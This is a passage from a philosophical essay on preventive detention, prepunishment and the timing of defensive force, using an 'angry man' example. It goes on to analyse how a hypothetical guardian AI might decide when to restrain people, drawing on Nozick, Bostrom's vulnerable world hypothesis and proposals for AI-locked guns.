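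### What the labels hide

Whether the law labels confinement punishment or prevention makes little difference to a confined person's ordinary day. Either way, he is locked in and misses his job and his children. But the label can determine whether a new law may extend his confinement, whether the state may confine him again for conduct it has already punished, and when he gets out.

A prisoner with a five-year sentence knows roughly when he will be free, even if the governor still thinks he is dangerous, but someone in preventive detention has to convince officials that he is safe, which is hard to do while locked up. M. complained that the authorities' refusal to relax the conditions of his detention left him unable to show that he was no longer dangerous. Corrado, a law professor, quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's objection in *Hendricks* that the civil label concealed an attempt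 to keep offenders locked up indefinitely after they had served their sentences.

Labels can also mislead in the opposite direction, as Robinson (2001) argues in *Punishing Dangerousness*. Under "three strikes" laws, an American court can give a repeat offender a life sentence. Legislators call this punishment, but a main purpose is to confine dangerous people. A man serving life for a fairly minor third offence may be told that he deserves it, when the real reason is a prediction about what he would do over the next thirty years. Because his term is officially a punishment, nobody has to check when he is sixty whether he is still dangerous.

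An honest official would tell the angry man why he was being held, what the evidence was, what would end the detention early, and the date it would end regardless. If the official could not tell him the last two, calling the detention preventive would do little to reassure him.

### Four views of the dangerous but responsible person

Robinson, who argued in 1984 that a defender may act as early as he needs to, objects to using criminal justice to prevent crime, though not to prevention itself. He argues that this use corrupts the system's judgements about what people deserve, makes the system less effective against crime in the long run, and is an expensive and ineffective way to detain dangerous people. On this view, prosecutors should not stretch the law of attempt to cover Thursday's purchase just because they want the man in a cell at the weekend. If the state holds him because he is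 dangerous, it should say so and use a separate civil procedure. This is good advice about how to restrain him, but it does not settle when restraint may begin.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse gives a stricter answer. In *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999), he observes that citizens accept many limits on their liberty for the common good but particularly fear the state's power to confine people for being dangerous. He would allow the state to confine people who deserve punishment or whose illness makes them not responsible for what they do. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, he calls the commitment of sexual predators "blatantly punishment by other means". Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* attributes a similar principle to Corrado, that the state may use no force against responsible people to control crime except punishment and the threat of it, however dangerous those people are.

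Under Morse's view, the police may not lock up the angry man until he has committed a crime. In most places he would first do so with Saturday's drive, although under the Model Penal Code it might be on Thursday. Until then, the state relies on the threat of prison, which treats him as someone who can still choose. But that threat does little to stop a man who plans to kill himself afterwards. Morse admits that his limits will make the public somewhat less safe. The added danger is small if the police can wait at the woman's door, and very large if they can't.

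Ferzan wants to fill the gap between crime and illness. She argues that a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, and she calls this "liability to preventive interference". *Danger*, which she wrote with Alexander, compares him to an attacker, whose own culpable conduct makes him liable to defensive force. Ferzan and Alexander would rather create openly preventive restrictions than distort the criminal law.

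On this account, the man is not liable on Wednesday, when he has only made up his mind. He probably becomes liable on Thursday, when he buys the gun to kill his former partner. The account would also protect most of the sleeping soldiers in McMahan's objection to preventive war, since they have not begun anything.

One could object that Ferzan is still holding the man for his intention, since another customer might buy the same gun and differ only in what he meant to do with it. But the law often judges an act by the intention behind it. Taking a neighbour's bicycle is theft if the taker means to keep it, but may not be if he means to return it in an hour. Buying the gun also goes beyond intending to kill, because the man has spent money on his plan, passed up a chance to drop it and obtained the means to carry it out. His complaint is weaker than it was on Wednesday because he has started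 to do what others are trying to stop.

In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, the legal philosopher Alec Walen (2011) argues that the state owes it to a responsible adult to presume that he will obey the law, and to hold him to account if he does not. This presumption of lawful conduct makes him immune from long-term preventive detention. A criminal can lose the presumption, "at least for a while", by showing through his crimes that he does not deserve it. Detention can then form part of his punishment, within the limits of proportionality.

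Walen's presumption is a way of treating people, not an estimate of what they will do, so even a good forecast would not rebut it. A juror must presume that a defendant is innocent even if she knows that most defendants turn out to be guilty. In the same way, a 90 per cent forecast would not take away the angry man's status, because he can lose it only through his own crimes.

If he has no record, Walen's view protects him from long-term detention throughout the week. If a court had convicted him last year of nearly killing her, he might already have lost some of that protection. The view would be much less attractive if any conviction could have this effect. Deputies in Pasco County arrested a man over his overgrown grass, and an offence of that kind shows almost nothing about whether he will respect other people's lives. Walen's argument concerns long-term detention, so it leaves open whether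 the police may hold someone for a night.

### When the police may restrain the angry man

Ferzan's account fits the example best, provided that Walen's concern limits the length of the restraint and Robinson's demand for honesty governs its form. Morse is right to distrust the state, but his rule makes it wait until the man's conduct counts as a crime. This encourages legislators to define crimes earlier and earlier, and then a man whom the police could have held for a weekend may go to prison for years. On the combined view, permissible restraint changes during the week as follows:

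| Stage | Is it a crime? | Restraint that seems permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Not unless he threatens her | None |
| Settled intention | Not unless he agrees on the plan with somebody | No confinement; perhaps a temporary bar on buying a gun |
| Buying the gun in order to kill her | Possibly an attempt | Taking the gun, ordering him to keep away from her, or a short detention if neither would protect her |
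| Driving to her house with the gun | Probably an attempt under the Model Penal Code | Stopping the car and arresting him |
| Raising the gun | Yes | Any necessary and proportionate force, including deadly force |

On Monday the police may still talk to him and warn her. Ferzan's account does not justify the bar on buying a gun, because he has not yet taken any step. The bar would have to be justified as the lesser evil. More than twenty American states have "red flag" laws, under which a judge can temporarily take guns from someone who seems dangerous, even if that person has committed no crime. Such an order restricts a person much less than jail does, and a judge can reverse it within weeks, but it still needs better evidence than an angry message.

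The police would need strong evidence that he had bought the gun to kill her before detaining him on Thursday, because the purchase alone looks innocent. They should first consider whether taking the gun or moving her to her sister's would be enough. If they detain him, he should see a judge within hours and stay somewhere other than a prison. They should release him without a criminal record when the danger has passed, or after a few days at most. The state would have to charge him with a crime to hold him longer.

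Detaining the man on Wednesday would be wrong because it would take away the liberty of a responsible person who had done nothing to make himself liable to lose it, and who might be released on Sunday because he had been harmless all along. The common objection is that detention would punish him for his intentions, but if it were brief, comfortable and free of blame, it would not be much like punishment.

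Drawing the line at the first step will allow some attacks that earlier detention would have prevented. If the man already owned a gun, he might do nothing visible between deciding on Wednesday and getting into his car on Saturday. The police could warn the woman, help her to leave and wait near her house, but they would have only forty minutes to stop him on the road.

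## Would a near-certain prediction justify earlier restraint?

One reason not to detain the angry man on Wednesday was that he might be harmless. A good enough forecast would remove most of that doubt. No existing method predicts one person's violence nearly that well, but suppose that on Monday the AI gives a 99 per cent chance that he will attack his former partner on Saturday. Suppose also that 99 of every 100 people given that figure do attack when nobody intervenes.

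### Certainty instead of closeness in time

Vergara thinks that closeness in time never mattered in itself. He imagines two cases in which a state, Echoa, can repel an attack by another state, Echor, only by striking now. In the first, there is a 5 per cent chance that Echor will attack in three days. In the second, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will attack in ten years. Vergara argues that a rule based on imminence would allow Echoa to strike in the first case but not the second, and he thinks it should be the reverse. He therefore calls force preemptive when the violation of rights is highly certain, however distant, and preventive when the violation is uncertain. He thinks preventive force is unjustified.

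He explains the older rule with the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of a "bias towards the near". Parfit thought it rational to care less about a future event because it might not happen, but not merely because it is far off. Since near events are usually more certain, writers on war may have thought nearness mattered when it was certainty that did.

Lawyers do not usually call an attack imminent if it will probably never happen, which weakens the first case. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, explains that anticipatory self-defence requires a state to be virtually certain that an attack is coming, and of its time, place and author. A 5 per cent chance would fail that test. Since the ordinary requirement already includes virtual certainty, the question is whether closeness in time matters as well.

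The second case tests this, but Vergara also makes the strike necessary by stipulating that Echoa must act now. Ten years would normally leave time for treaties, fortifications and a change of government in Echor, and most people would probably tell Echoa to try those first, even at 95 per cent certainty. The case may show that certainty and necessity together can outweigh distance in time, but it does not show that certainty alone can.

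Vergara also gives two reasons why a state is not permitted to strike when the chance of invasion is only 10 per cent. Striking would be reckless, as drunk driving is, and the other state has not yet violated anyone's rights, so it keeps its own right not to be harmed. A better forecast would remove the first reason, but the second applies equally at 95 per cent, because Echor still hasn't done anything. Vergara must either give up the second reason or explain how a high probability can make someone lose a right he has done nothing to forfeit.

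### Punishing a crime before it happens

Philosophers have debated a related question since 1992, when Christopher New asked whether the police could fairly punish a crime in advance if they were certain it would happen. In his example, retold in Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Algy radios Ben, a police officer, to say he will speed the next morning. If Ben issues the ticket now, Algy will pay the fine, but if Ben waits, Algy will flee the country. Ben writes the ticket with the next day's date and cashes a cheque from Algy's wife, and Algy speeds at 10:31 the next morning.

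New thought that only prejudice would make people object to Ben fining Algy before he commits the offence, since Algy will deserve the fine and will escape it if Ben waits. He compared punishment to paying for goods, which a customer may do before or after delivery. He concluded that people's limited knowledge of the future may be the only reason they cannot practise prepunishment.

Algy's consent makes the example easier to accept, and a fine he offers to pay looks like a fee. In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman changes the case so that Ben arrests Algy against his will, jails him for a night and releases him in time to speed. Kaiserman still finds nothing wrong with prepunishment in principle, although he thinks the conditions for it will almost never arise.

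Many people would object that Algy is innocent when Ben punishes him. New answered that this depends on what "innocent" means. If it means that Algy never commits the crime or that his state of mind is blameless, he is not innocent, because he will speed and already intends to. If it means only that he has not committed the crime yet, the objection just restates that the punishment comes before the crime. Kaiserman adds that people sometimes seem to deserve things for what they are going to do. For example, a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission may deserve honour before he leaves.

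New's argument gives limited support for detaining the angry man. Ben knows that Algy will speed, so he is not jailing Algy to prevent it. The police would detain the angry man to prevent an attack, and if he never attacks, they have no crime to punish. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, observes that even New would not defend punishing someone for a crime he never commits. The police would need another justification for holding the man.

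### The chance to refrain

In a 1994 reply to New, Saul Smilansky argued that a would-be offender can still decide against the crime, even at the last minute. He held that punishing someone during this "window of moral opportunity" fails to respect him as a person capable of not committing the offence.

New answered that if we know how someone will choose, waiting for him to choose is an empty gesture. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), he also argued that respect can favour acting early, because believing a man who announces that he will break the law is one way to take him seriously. Kaiserman offers a comparison in which Algy has a time machine and could go back and burn his car before his past offences. Algy could still undo those offences, but if he was never going to, nobody would think that ability a reason not to punish him.

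A person can still have a choice when a forecast of what they will do is nearly certain. Kaiserman knows that a colleague who cycles in fine weather will cycle to work tomorrow, because it will be sunny, but the colleague will still be choosing freely.

New's replies work less well for restraint than for early punishment. After Ben punishes Algy early, Algy is still free not to commit the offence the next morning. Police who detain the angry man from Wednesday to Sunday need not call him guilty, so they avoid one kind of disrespect, but they take away his chance to refrain on Saturday.

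That choice is not worth the woman's life, but the police can often protect her and still leave him the choice. If officers wait at her house, the man can turn back at any point in the forty-minute drive, and she should be safe whether he does or not. She would also be safe at her sister's. Taking his gun leaves him some choice, and detention leaves him almost none. His chance to refrain is therefore a reason to protect her without confining him when that is about as safe as confining him. This is easier if the forecast includes the time and place of the attack.

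### Why imminence might matter even to someone who is certain

Yaffe argues that a defender should sometimes wait for an attack to be imminent, even when certain it will happen. He begins with the principle that punishing someone for a crime is just only if the person commits it. Payment has no such condition, since a customer may rightly pay for goods she has not received.

To defend this principle, Yaffe borrows an idea from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German philosopher, who held that a punishment is just only if the person punished can recognise that it is just. That person must therefore be able to accept the crime as his own. Yaffe thinks people can dread what they are going to do but cannot feel guilty about it yet. Philosophers disagree about whether future events are already real. Judges cannot settle that dispute, so Yaffe thinks they should not punish anyone on the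 assumption that a future crime is real.

Prevention does not have to meet this condition, because a successful defender always harms someone for a crime that never happens. Yet Yaffe thinks desert is sometimes part of the justification. A woman who kills an attacker may say he got what he deserved for what he was going to do. She is comparing what happened with a world in which he murdered her and received the same harm as his punishment. The closer he comes to the murder before she stops him, the more alike the two worlds are. Someone who cares about desert therefore has a reason to wait until the attack is imminent.

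Yaffe raises a good objection to his own argument, which is that harming a man just before he commits a murder may be as undeserved as harming him a week earlier. Similarly, a red shirt looks more like red trousers than a green shirt does, but someone who needs trousers has no reason to choose the red shirt. Yaffe replies that a person about to do wrong can feel something closer to guilt than someone planning to do it later. His evidence is his own introspection and experiments in which people valued a future reward much more in the last moments before it was due. The reply is weak because impatience for money is not much like guilt, and Yaffe admits that it may not be entirely satisfactory.

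Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only prevention that is justified by what the person deserves. It could apply to a woman who kills her abusive husband in his sleep. Yaffe allows that she might be justified, but he thinks she would still have wronged her husband. It would not apply to holding the angry man in a guarded hotel for a weekend, because that can be defended without claiming he deserves it. Yaffe therefore gives a reason to delay some kinds of harsh force, but hardly any reason to delay mild restraint.

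### "The Minority Report"

In Philip K. Dick's short story "The Minority Report", three mutants called precogs foresee murders, and the police arrest the future murderers before they can act. But if the police prevent a murder, the forecast seems to have been false, because what the precogs foresaw never happens.

Greene (2022) solves the puzzle in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* by treating the forecast as a claim about what would happen if nobody intervened. An arrest that prevents the attack does not make that claim false, just as a successful operation does not prove that the patient would have lived without it.

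The AI's forecast is also conditional, since it gives a 99 per cent chance that the angry man will attack if nobody intervenes. Once the police have locked him up, the chance that he will attack on Saturday is close to zero. Kaiserman points out that nobody can know that a crime will happen while seriously considering whether to prevent it. An officer who detains the man can therefore be certain only that he would have attacked if nobody had intervened.

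The forecast also leaves out what would happen if the police did something milder. According to *Retributivism and Prepunishment*, prepunishment arguably requires excellent foreknowledge of two possible worlds, one with the punishment and one without it. The necessity test requires more than two, and the estimates might look like these invented ones:

| Response | Chance that he attacks her within a month |
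|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 99 per cent |
| Talking to him | 40 per cent |
| Taking his gun | 20 per cent |
| Detaining him until Sunday | 10 per cent |
| Helping her to stay somewhere secret | 4 per cent |

The 99 per cent in the first row does not determine any of the other figures. In this example, detaining him would leave her in more danger than helping her hide, because he might be angrier when he came out. Kaiserman describes an extreme case, in which Jim jails Rosie for a future assault, which enrages her so much that she assaults him when he releases her.

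Greene also argues that prepunishment already exists. He compares two stories about a man named John. In the first, precogs report that John will soon murder his former wife, and agents arrest him at his apartment. In the second, John's friends make the same report, and detectives follow him and arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun. Greene says the officers in both stories act on the same belief about what John would have done, and that it makes no moral difference where their evidence came from. If a court convicts the second John of attempted murder for what he would have done, it is prepunishing him. Some American courts come close to this when they ask whether the defendant would probably have finished the crime without interruption.

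But the stories also differ in what John has done. In the first he is still at home, while in the second he has driven to the house with a gun. In his argument, Greene treats the drive as evidence of what would have followed. He also describes a rival reading of the law, on which the court punishes John for his intention and the steps he took. A perfect forecast could replace the drive if the drive is only evidence, but not if it is part of the wrong John is punished for. Greene does not claim that either reading is always correct. The rival reading fits better with Ferzan's view that a person becomes liable to preventive interference by beginning a course of criminal conduct.

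### Telling him the forecast

The title of Dick's story comes from another problem with forecasts, which is that learning of a forecast can change what a person does. The police chief learns that the precogs have predicted he will murder a man he has never met. The first precog foresaw the murder. The second foresaw that the chief would read the first report and decide not to kill anyone, and the third foresaw that he would learn of the second report and kill the man after all. The forecasts differ because the chief knows something different in each one. Other suspects do not raise this problem because they never see their forecasts.

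The angry man might also change his mind if somebody told him his forecast. Suppose that he has a 90 per cent chance of attacking if nobody speaks to him, and that the higher the figure he hears, the more it alarms him. If the AI tells him that his chance is *p*, his real chance becomes:

0.9 − 0.8*p*

If the AI tells him 90 per cent, his chance of attacking falls to 18 per cent, which makes the announcement false. The only figure that stays true once he hears it is 50 per cent, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. An AI trained only to make accurate announcements might therefore tell him 50 per cent, which would leave the woman in much more danger than telling him 90 per cent. A conditional statement avoids this conflict. The AI can tell him that he had a 90 per cent chance of attacking before anyone spoke to him, which remains true even if the news frightens him into staying at home.

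This is a good reason to warn him before using force. Nobody can show that detention is necessary without estimating what a warning would do, and a warning gives him the chance to refrain. A warning also affects how others may treat him if he carries on. If he buys a gun on Thursday after officers have told him what they expect, he can hardly claim that he was only venting.

A warning could also make him hide his plans or attack on Thursday instead of Saturday. The police should therefore alert the woman and help her get somewhere safe before they speak to him. If the AI forecasts that a warning would make him more dangerous, they may have to skip it.

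### Evidence about other people

In *Future law* (2006), Roy Sorensen objects to prepunishment for a different reason. He starts with the King's Messenger in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who is in prison for a crime he has not yet committed. Sorensen argues that a crime can justify a guilty verdict only if it helped to cause that verdict. A future crime cannot cause a present verdict, however certain the crime is.

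His theory would explain why courts are reluctant to convict people on statistics alone. In an example Kaiserman uses, either Alan or Beatrice must have committed a murder, and men committed 95 per cent of past murders. It would be wrong to convict Alan on that basis, yet a jury could convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right only 90 per cent of the time. The murder caused the eyewitness's testimony but not the statistics.

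Judith Jarvis Thomson had given a similar explanation in 1986. Suppose a taxi causes an accident at night, and one company runs six of the town's ten taxis. The company is probably responsible, but its share of the taxis has no causal connection with this accident. Thomson thought a court needs individualised evidence, which does have such a connection. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking whether the evidence would probably have been different if the defendant had not done what was alleged. If another company's taxi had caused the accident, an eyewitness would probably have described that taxi, but the first company would still have run six of the ten.

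Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argue that this test matters because of incentives. Suppose most of the crowd at a stadium climbed over the fence, and a court fines one spectator for that reason alone. He would face the same fine if he had bought a ticket, so the law gives him little reason to buy one.

These objections only partly apply to a forecast based on the angry man's own conduct. Such a forecast fails Sorensen's test, but Kaiserman shows that the test is too strict. A jury may rely on testimony that the defendant announced his plan the day before a killing, even though the killing did not cause that testimony. The defendant's intention caused both the announcement and the killing. Similarly, the angry man's plan could cause both the gun purchase and the attack.

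The test proposed by Enoch, Spectre and Fisher gives a mixed result. If the man had no plan, he probably would not have bought the gun, so the purchase is good evidence of the plan. But the evidence on Thursday will probably look the same even if he is going to change his mind on Friday, so his conduct can show only that he has started to carry out the plan. To reach 99 per cent, the AI must also rely on how often similar people went through with similar plans.

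Personal information is not always individualised evidence in Thomson's sense. A schoolchild's D grade in Pasco County was a fact about that child, but no plan to commit a crime caused it. The police could test the forecast about the angry man by rerunning it without his messages, purchases and movements. If the predicted probability stayed close to 99 per cent, the forecast would depend mainly on the kind of man he is, and he could have done little to avoid it.

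This would be unfair to him even if the police did not blame him for anything. If they detain men like him regardless of how those men behave, he cannot stay free by behaving well.

### Detaining him on Wednesday

Several objections to prepunishment do not apply if the police detain the man without blaming him. The police reach no verdict, so Sorensen's theory of verdicts does not apply. They do not claim that he deserves detention, so they need not show that his crime is real. Greene's *The consequentialist problem with prepunishment* objects that threats of prepunishment do not deter, but detention does not depend on deterrence, because it physically stops him.

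Certainty does not make the angry man liable to force on Wednesday, however, and Walen's presumption that he will obey the law does not depend on the odds. Kaiserman's argument for harming people because of duties they will have later does not justify detaining him either. Suppose A is about to punch V, and V knows that B will punch him tomorrow, although B does not intend to yet. Kaiserman thinks that V may pull B in front of him as a shield, because B's assault tomorrow will give B a duty to bear such harm for V. By similar reasoning, the police could harm the angry man now because of the duty he will have after attacking the woman on Saturday. But if detention works, he will not attack her or acquire the duty.

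The police could still argue that detaining him is the lesser evil. A near-certain forecast makes this much easier to show, because nearly everyone they detained would otherwise have attacked. Suppose the woman cannot leave, officers cannot reach her in time, and the AI has good evidence that neither a warning nor the loss of his gun would stop him. A few days of comfortable detention would then be a small harm compared with her almost certain death, and would be justified even though he had not yet taken any step toward attacking her.

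Such cases would be rare, because police with a forecast accurate enough to justify the detention would usually have time to protect her in another way. The man would also have a strong claim to compensation. Because a lesser evil must be much smaller than the harm it prevents, the argument could support holding him for a few days, but not killing him on Wednesday or imprisoning him for twenty years.

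## What may a guardian AI do before an attack begins?

A guardian AI uses force only to stop aggression. It would have to work with forecasts that are much less certain than 99 per cent. How early it may act depends partly on whether its designers have it minimise harm or give it side constraints, and also on how quickly it can reach an attacker.

### The minimiser's threshold

An AI that minimises harm needs four numbers to decide whether to restrain the angry man. Let *p* be the chance that he will attack if nobody intervenes, *H* the harm the attack would do, *e* the chance that restraint would stop it, and *C* the cost of restraining him. Restraint prevents *p* × *e* × *H* of harm on average, and costs *C* whether or not he was dangerous. The AI should therefore restrain him when:

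*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

Suppose that an attack is 100 times as bad as the restraint, and that the restraint works half the time. Then *C* is 1, *e* is 0.5 and *H* is 100, so the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent.

The test in the base-rate example flagged 10,089 people in a city of a million, of whom 0.9 per cent would attack. That is below the 2 per cent threshold, so the AI does not restrain them. Restraining them all would do 10,089 units of harm and prevent only 4,500, by stopping 45 attacks. When the police used the same test on 1,000 men who had already alarmed somebody, it flagged 99, of whom 91 per cent would attack. The AI restrains those 99, which also prevents 45 attacks but does only 99 units of harm.

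Better forecasts can also reduce the number of people the AI restrains. Without the test, each of the 1,000 men has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, and the AI would restrain all of them. With the test, the risk among the 901 unflagged men falls to about 1 per cent, and the AI would leave them free.

The rule is very sensitive to how bad an attack is relative to the restraint, which nobody can measure. If an attack is 250 times as bad instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent, and the AI restrains all 10,089 people in the city, including 9,999 who would never have hurt anyone. Reasonable people could easily disagree about the ratio by that much.

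The formula also compares restraint only with doing nothing, whereas the necessity condition requires a comparison with milder measures. Suppose that a visit from an officer does 0.05 units of harm and stops 40 per cent of attacks. Detention, which stops 50 per cent, then prevents only ten more attacks in every hundred and does 0.95 units more harm. The threshold for choosing detention over the visit is 0.95 / (0.1 × 100), or 9.5 per cent. An AI that did not consider the visit would detain people whose risk was between 2 and 9.5 per cent when it should have sent an officer to talk to them.

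A more serious problem is that the formula ignores what anyone has done. The woman would be at least as safe in a guarded cell as she would be with the man in one. If confining her does the same harm as confining him and always works, the threshold for locking her up is 1 per cent, half the threshold for locking him up. A minimiser would therefore choose to imprison the victim rather than the man. Its designers could tell it to count harm to her as worse, but that would rely on a judgement about who is responsible for the danger, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

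### Nozick on early force

A guardian AI with side constraints starts from that judgement. Nozick discussed the timing of force in two sections of his book, "Preemptive Attack" and "Preventive Restraint". In the first, he asked why a country may strike a neighbour that is about to attack, but not one that is merely growing stronger and might attack some day. He thought the difference was more than one of probability. He suggested that an act is not wrong, and nobody may forbid it, if it will do no harm unless the person makes a further major decision to do wrong. The exception is an act that the person has planned as a prelude to the wrong.

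Under this principle, a guardian AI may not stop an ordinary customer from buying a handgun, even though he might one day decide to shoot somebody. It may stop the angry man on Thursday, because he is buying the gun as part of his plan, but on Wednesday there is no act to stop. Nozick and Ferzan draw the line at about the same place, though Nozick was writing about which acts people may prohibit and Ferzan about who is liable to interference.

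In the second section, Nozick considered curfews, compulsory visits to a probation officer and detention for people who seem likely to commit crimes. He thought restraint might be legitimate for someone who can no longer choose and is like a mechanism already set in motion. If the danger depends on a wrongful decision that the person has not yet made, Nozick's earlier principle rules out restraint. People can be very predictable and still be choosing, as in Kaiserman's example of the cycling colleague, so we cannot conclude from a forecast of 99 per cent alone that the angry man is like a mechanism.

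In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people who legitimately restrict others to protect themselves must compensate them for being barred from risky acts that might have turned out to be harmless. His example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. They owe him only the amount by which his taxi fares exceed what he would have spent on a car. For preventive detention, he imagined a fenced and guarded area with resort hotels and recreation, where the public might charge detainees no more than their usual rent and food bills.

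Compensation makes false positives expensive for the people who order the restraint. At $1,000 per person, a city would pay about $10 million to restrain everyone its test flagged, and $99,000 to restrain the 99 men in the narrower group. It would have to pay the real attackers too, since nobody could tell which they were. Some voters would hate paying them, and a few men might make threats to get a free weekend in a hotel, so limiting the payment to lost wages and other actual losses would be sensible.

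An AI that follows side constraints still has to consider probabilities. The man in the doorway on Saturday might be lifting a telephone. If the AI refused ever to risk harming someone who was not liable, it could do nothing even then, so its designers must specify how sure it has to be before it acts. That threshold would apply to what he is doing now, which cameras can show, rather than to what he will decide to do later.

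### How quickly the guardian can act

A guardian AI's last effective moment might come much later than that of the police. Suppose that 1,000 men send the message that the angry man sent on Monday. By Thursday 150 of them try to buy a gun, on Saturday 110 set out for a former partner's house, and 100 raise the weapon. These numbers are invented, but the count would presumably fall in some such way. The slower the guardian, the more harmless men it must restrain to stop all 100 attackers:

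| What the guardian can do | Latest time it can act | Men it restrains | Men who would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a court order that takes five days | Monday | 1,000 | 900 |
| Block gun sales | Thursday, in the shop | 150 | 50 |
| Send officers who are thirty minutes away | Saturday, ten minutes into the drive | 110 | 10 |
| Jam the gun or block the doorway within a second | Saturday, at the door | 100 | 0 |

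The last guardian hardly needs to forecast anything. It watches 900 men change their minds and never touches them. For a defender like this, detaining the man on Wednesday fails the necessity test even if the forecast is perfect, because waiting is just as safe and restricts him less.

Waiting is as safe as acting early only if the late measure works. If the device in the hallway fails one time in twenty, five of the 100 women are attacked, so a guardian that expects this should also act earlier. It can warn the women and stop the cars, but it still has no reason to lock anyone up on Monday.

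Speed has other drawbacks. A machine that can block a doorway within a second has to be near the door and already watching. If the woman agrees to have it in her hallway for a weekend, most objections no longer apply. But a guardian that was equally fast everywhere would need a machine in every home and street, so people would give up a great deal of privacy to avoid a small number of wrongful detentions. The guardian would also have to act before any human could check its judgement.

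### Attacks that leave no late chance

Some attacks cannot be stopped at the last moment. Someone who wants to start an epidemic could carry a vial of a contagious virus onto a train and open it without anybody noticing. By the time the first passengers fell ill, they might have infected people in several cities. Being able to act within a second would not help a guardian that didn't already know about the vial, so the last chance to stop the attack may come weeks earlier, when the attacker obtains his last ingredient.

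*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case for preventing such attacks early. Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city. If a government suppressed the physics, scientists elsewhere would soon rediscover it, and if it confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. Bostrom thought many cities would be destroyed, some by people who only wanted to see what would happen.

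The physics turned out to be less dangerous than that, but another invention may not be. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless states become far better at preventive policing, at cooperating with one another, or at both. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He reasons that because people's motives vary, a large enough population will include a few people who want to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

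The Next Web (2019) lists preventive policing as one of four ways to protect such a world, along with restricting technology, changing the range of human motives and establishing effective global governance. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, describes a suggestion Bostrom made in an interview. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras facing in several directions, and AI would monitor the pictures. He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but does observe that a general capacity to stop these attacks would require it. Bostrom concludes that there is some reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other reasons may outweigh it.

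Under the minimiser's formula, this reason could be dangerously strong. If one death counts as 100 and a virus could kill a million people, *H* is 100 million, and the threshold for restraint falls to one in 50 million. An AI following that rule might confine a virology student because of one bitter remark. Nobody can estimate a person's chance of starting an epidemic to within one in 50 million, so the AI would restrain people mostly because of errors in its estimates.

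Surveillance on this scale would also produce many false alarms. If AI monitors wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, they would flag about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. Governments would have to respond to every flag as if millions of lives depended on it, so they could seldom limit their response to a polite visit.

A worse danger is that a government that could see everything could use the cameras to find every journalist and organiser who opposed it, and might never lose power. That could be as lasting a disaster as the ones Bostrom wants to prevent. Constant surveillance might also create more potential attackers, by angering some people enough that they want to destroy the system. Bostrom can reply that nearly everyone would accept more surveillance if the alternative were the regular destruction of whole regions. They probably would, but this only supports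 surveillance once such a weapon plainly exists. He thinks surveillance would sometimes have to begin before the weapon was invented, when the public would have the least evidence that it was needed.

A guardian AI as defined here could not introduce the tags. Most people who refused to wear one would be harmless, and forcing them to would coerce them for a purpose other than stopping their own aggression. A legislature might impose the tags as a lesser evil, but the AI could not do so on its own authority.

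The preventive policing Bostrom describes means seeing illegal acts as they happen and stopping them. Police who seize a lethal virus that a laboratory worker is secretly growing are responding to what the worker has already done, rather than to a forecast. If the law forbids unlicensed people to possess the virus, possession is already a crime, and officers can act weeks before any release without predicting what anybody will decide. The case for acting early against an epidemic is therefore mainly a case for watching dangerous materials closely and forbidding an early step such as possession.

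Bostrom suggests several narrower measures of this kind. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms, and governments could license amateur biologists. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being allowed to buy a machine that makes it. These measures take a little of each biologist's time and money and do not depend on identifying the one who is planning murder. They would not stop an attacker who could make his weapon from household goods, and Bostrom's argument leads to cameras round everyone's neck only if the threat is of that kind.

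### Warnings, guards and gun locks

The angry man's plan does not require such extreme measures. The mildest response is to warn the woman. A warning uses no force, but a mistaken one can still do harm, for example if it leads her to stop him from seeing their children. The guardian should tell her what he wrote and how uncertain the forecast is, and let her draw her own conclusion.

A guard at the door or a secret place to stay would protect her without taking anything from him, but it would burden someone who has done nothing wrong. She might accept a weekend at her sister's, but she could lose her job if she hid for a year. The longer the danger lasts, the harder it is to say that moving her is milder than restricting him, particularly once he has bought the gun.

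Another way to protect her is to lock the weapon. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes putting an AI in every gun that would lock it when firing would be wrong. In its retelling of the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the AI knows that the rifle is in the gunman's car and has already alerted the police. The rifle locks when he tries to get it into position in the car park. If he then attacks people with a knife, the officers' guns still work, because the AI in them concludes that shooting him is permissible to save lives.

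Bringsjord and colleagues tested the reasoning in two simple simulations on an ordinary laptop. The AI worked from formal rules, including one that killing an innocent person is wrong because it ends that person's chance of reaching any future goal. It took less than a second to prove that it must lock the attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock a police officer's. These results show that a computer can draw the right conclusion quickly once it has the facts, but not that it can find those facts itself. The AI must know what the gunman intends, and in the simulations the programmers gave it that information.

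The three seconds also matter. If a gun stays locked until the AI has proved that firing is permissible, a woman under attack may be killed before her own pistol unlocks. The alternative is to leave the gun unlocked until the AI has proved that firing is wrong, which gives an attacker most of a second to shoot. Designers could choose this second arrangement and try to speed up the proof, but its worst failure would still be wrongly disarming a victim.

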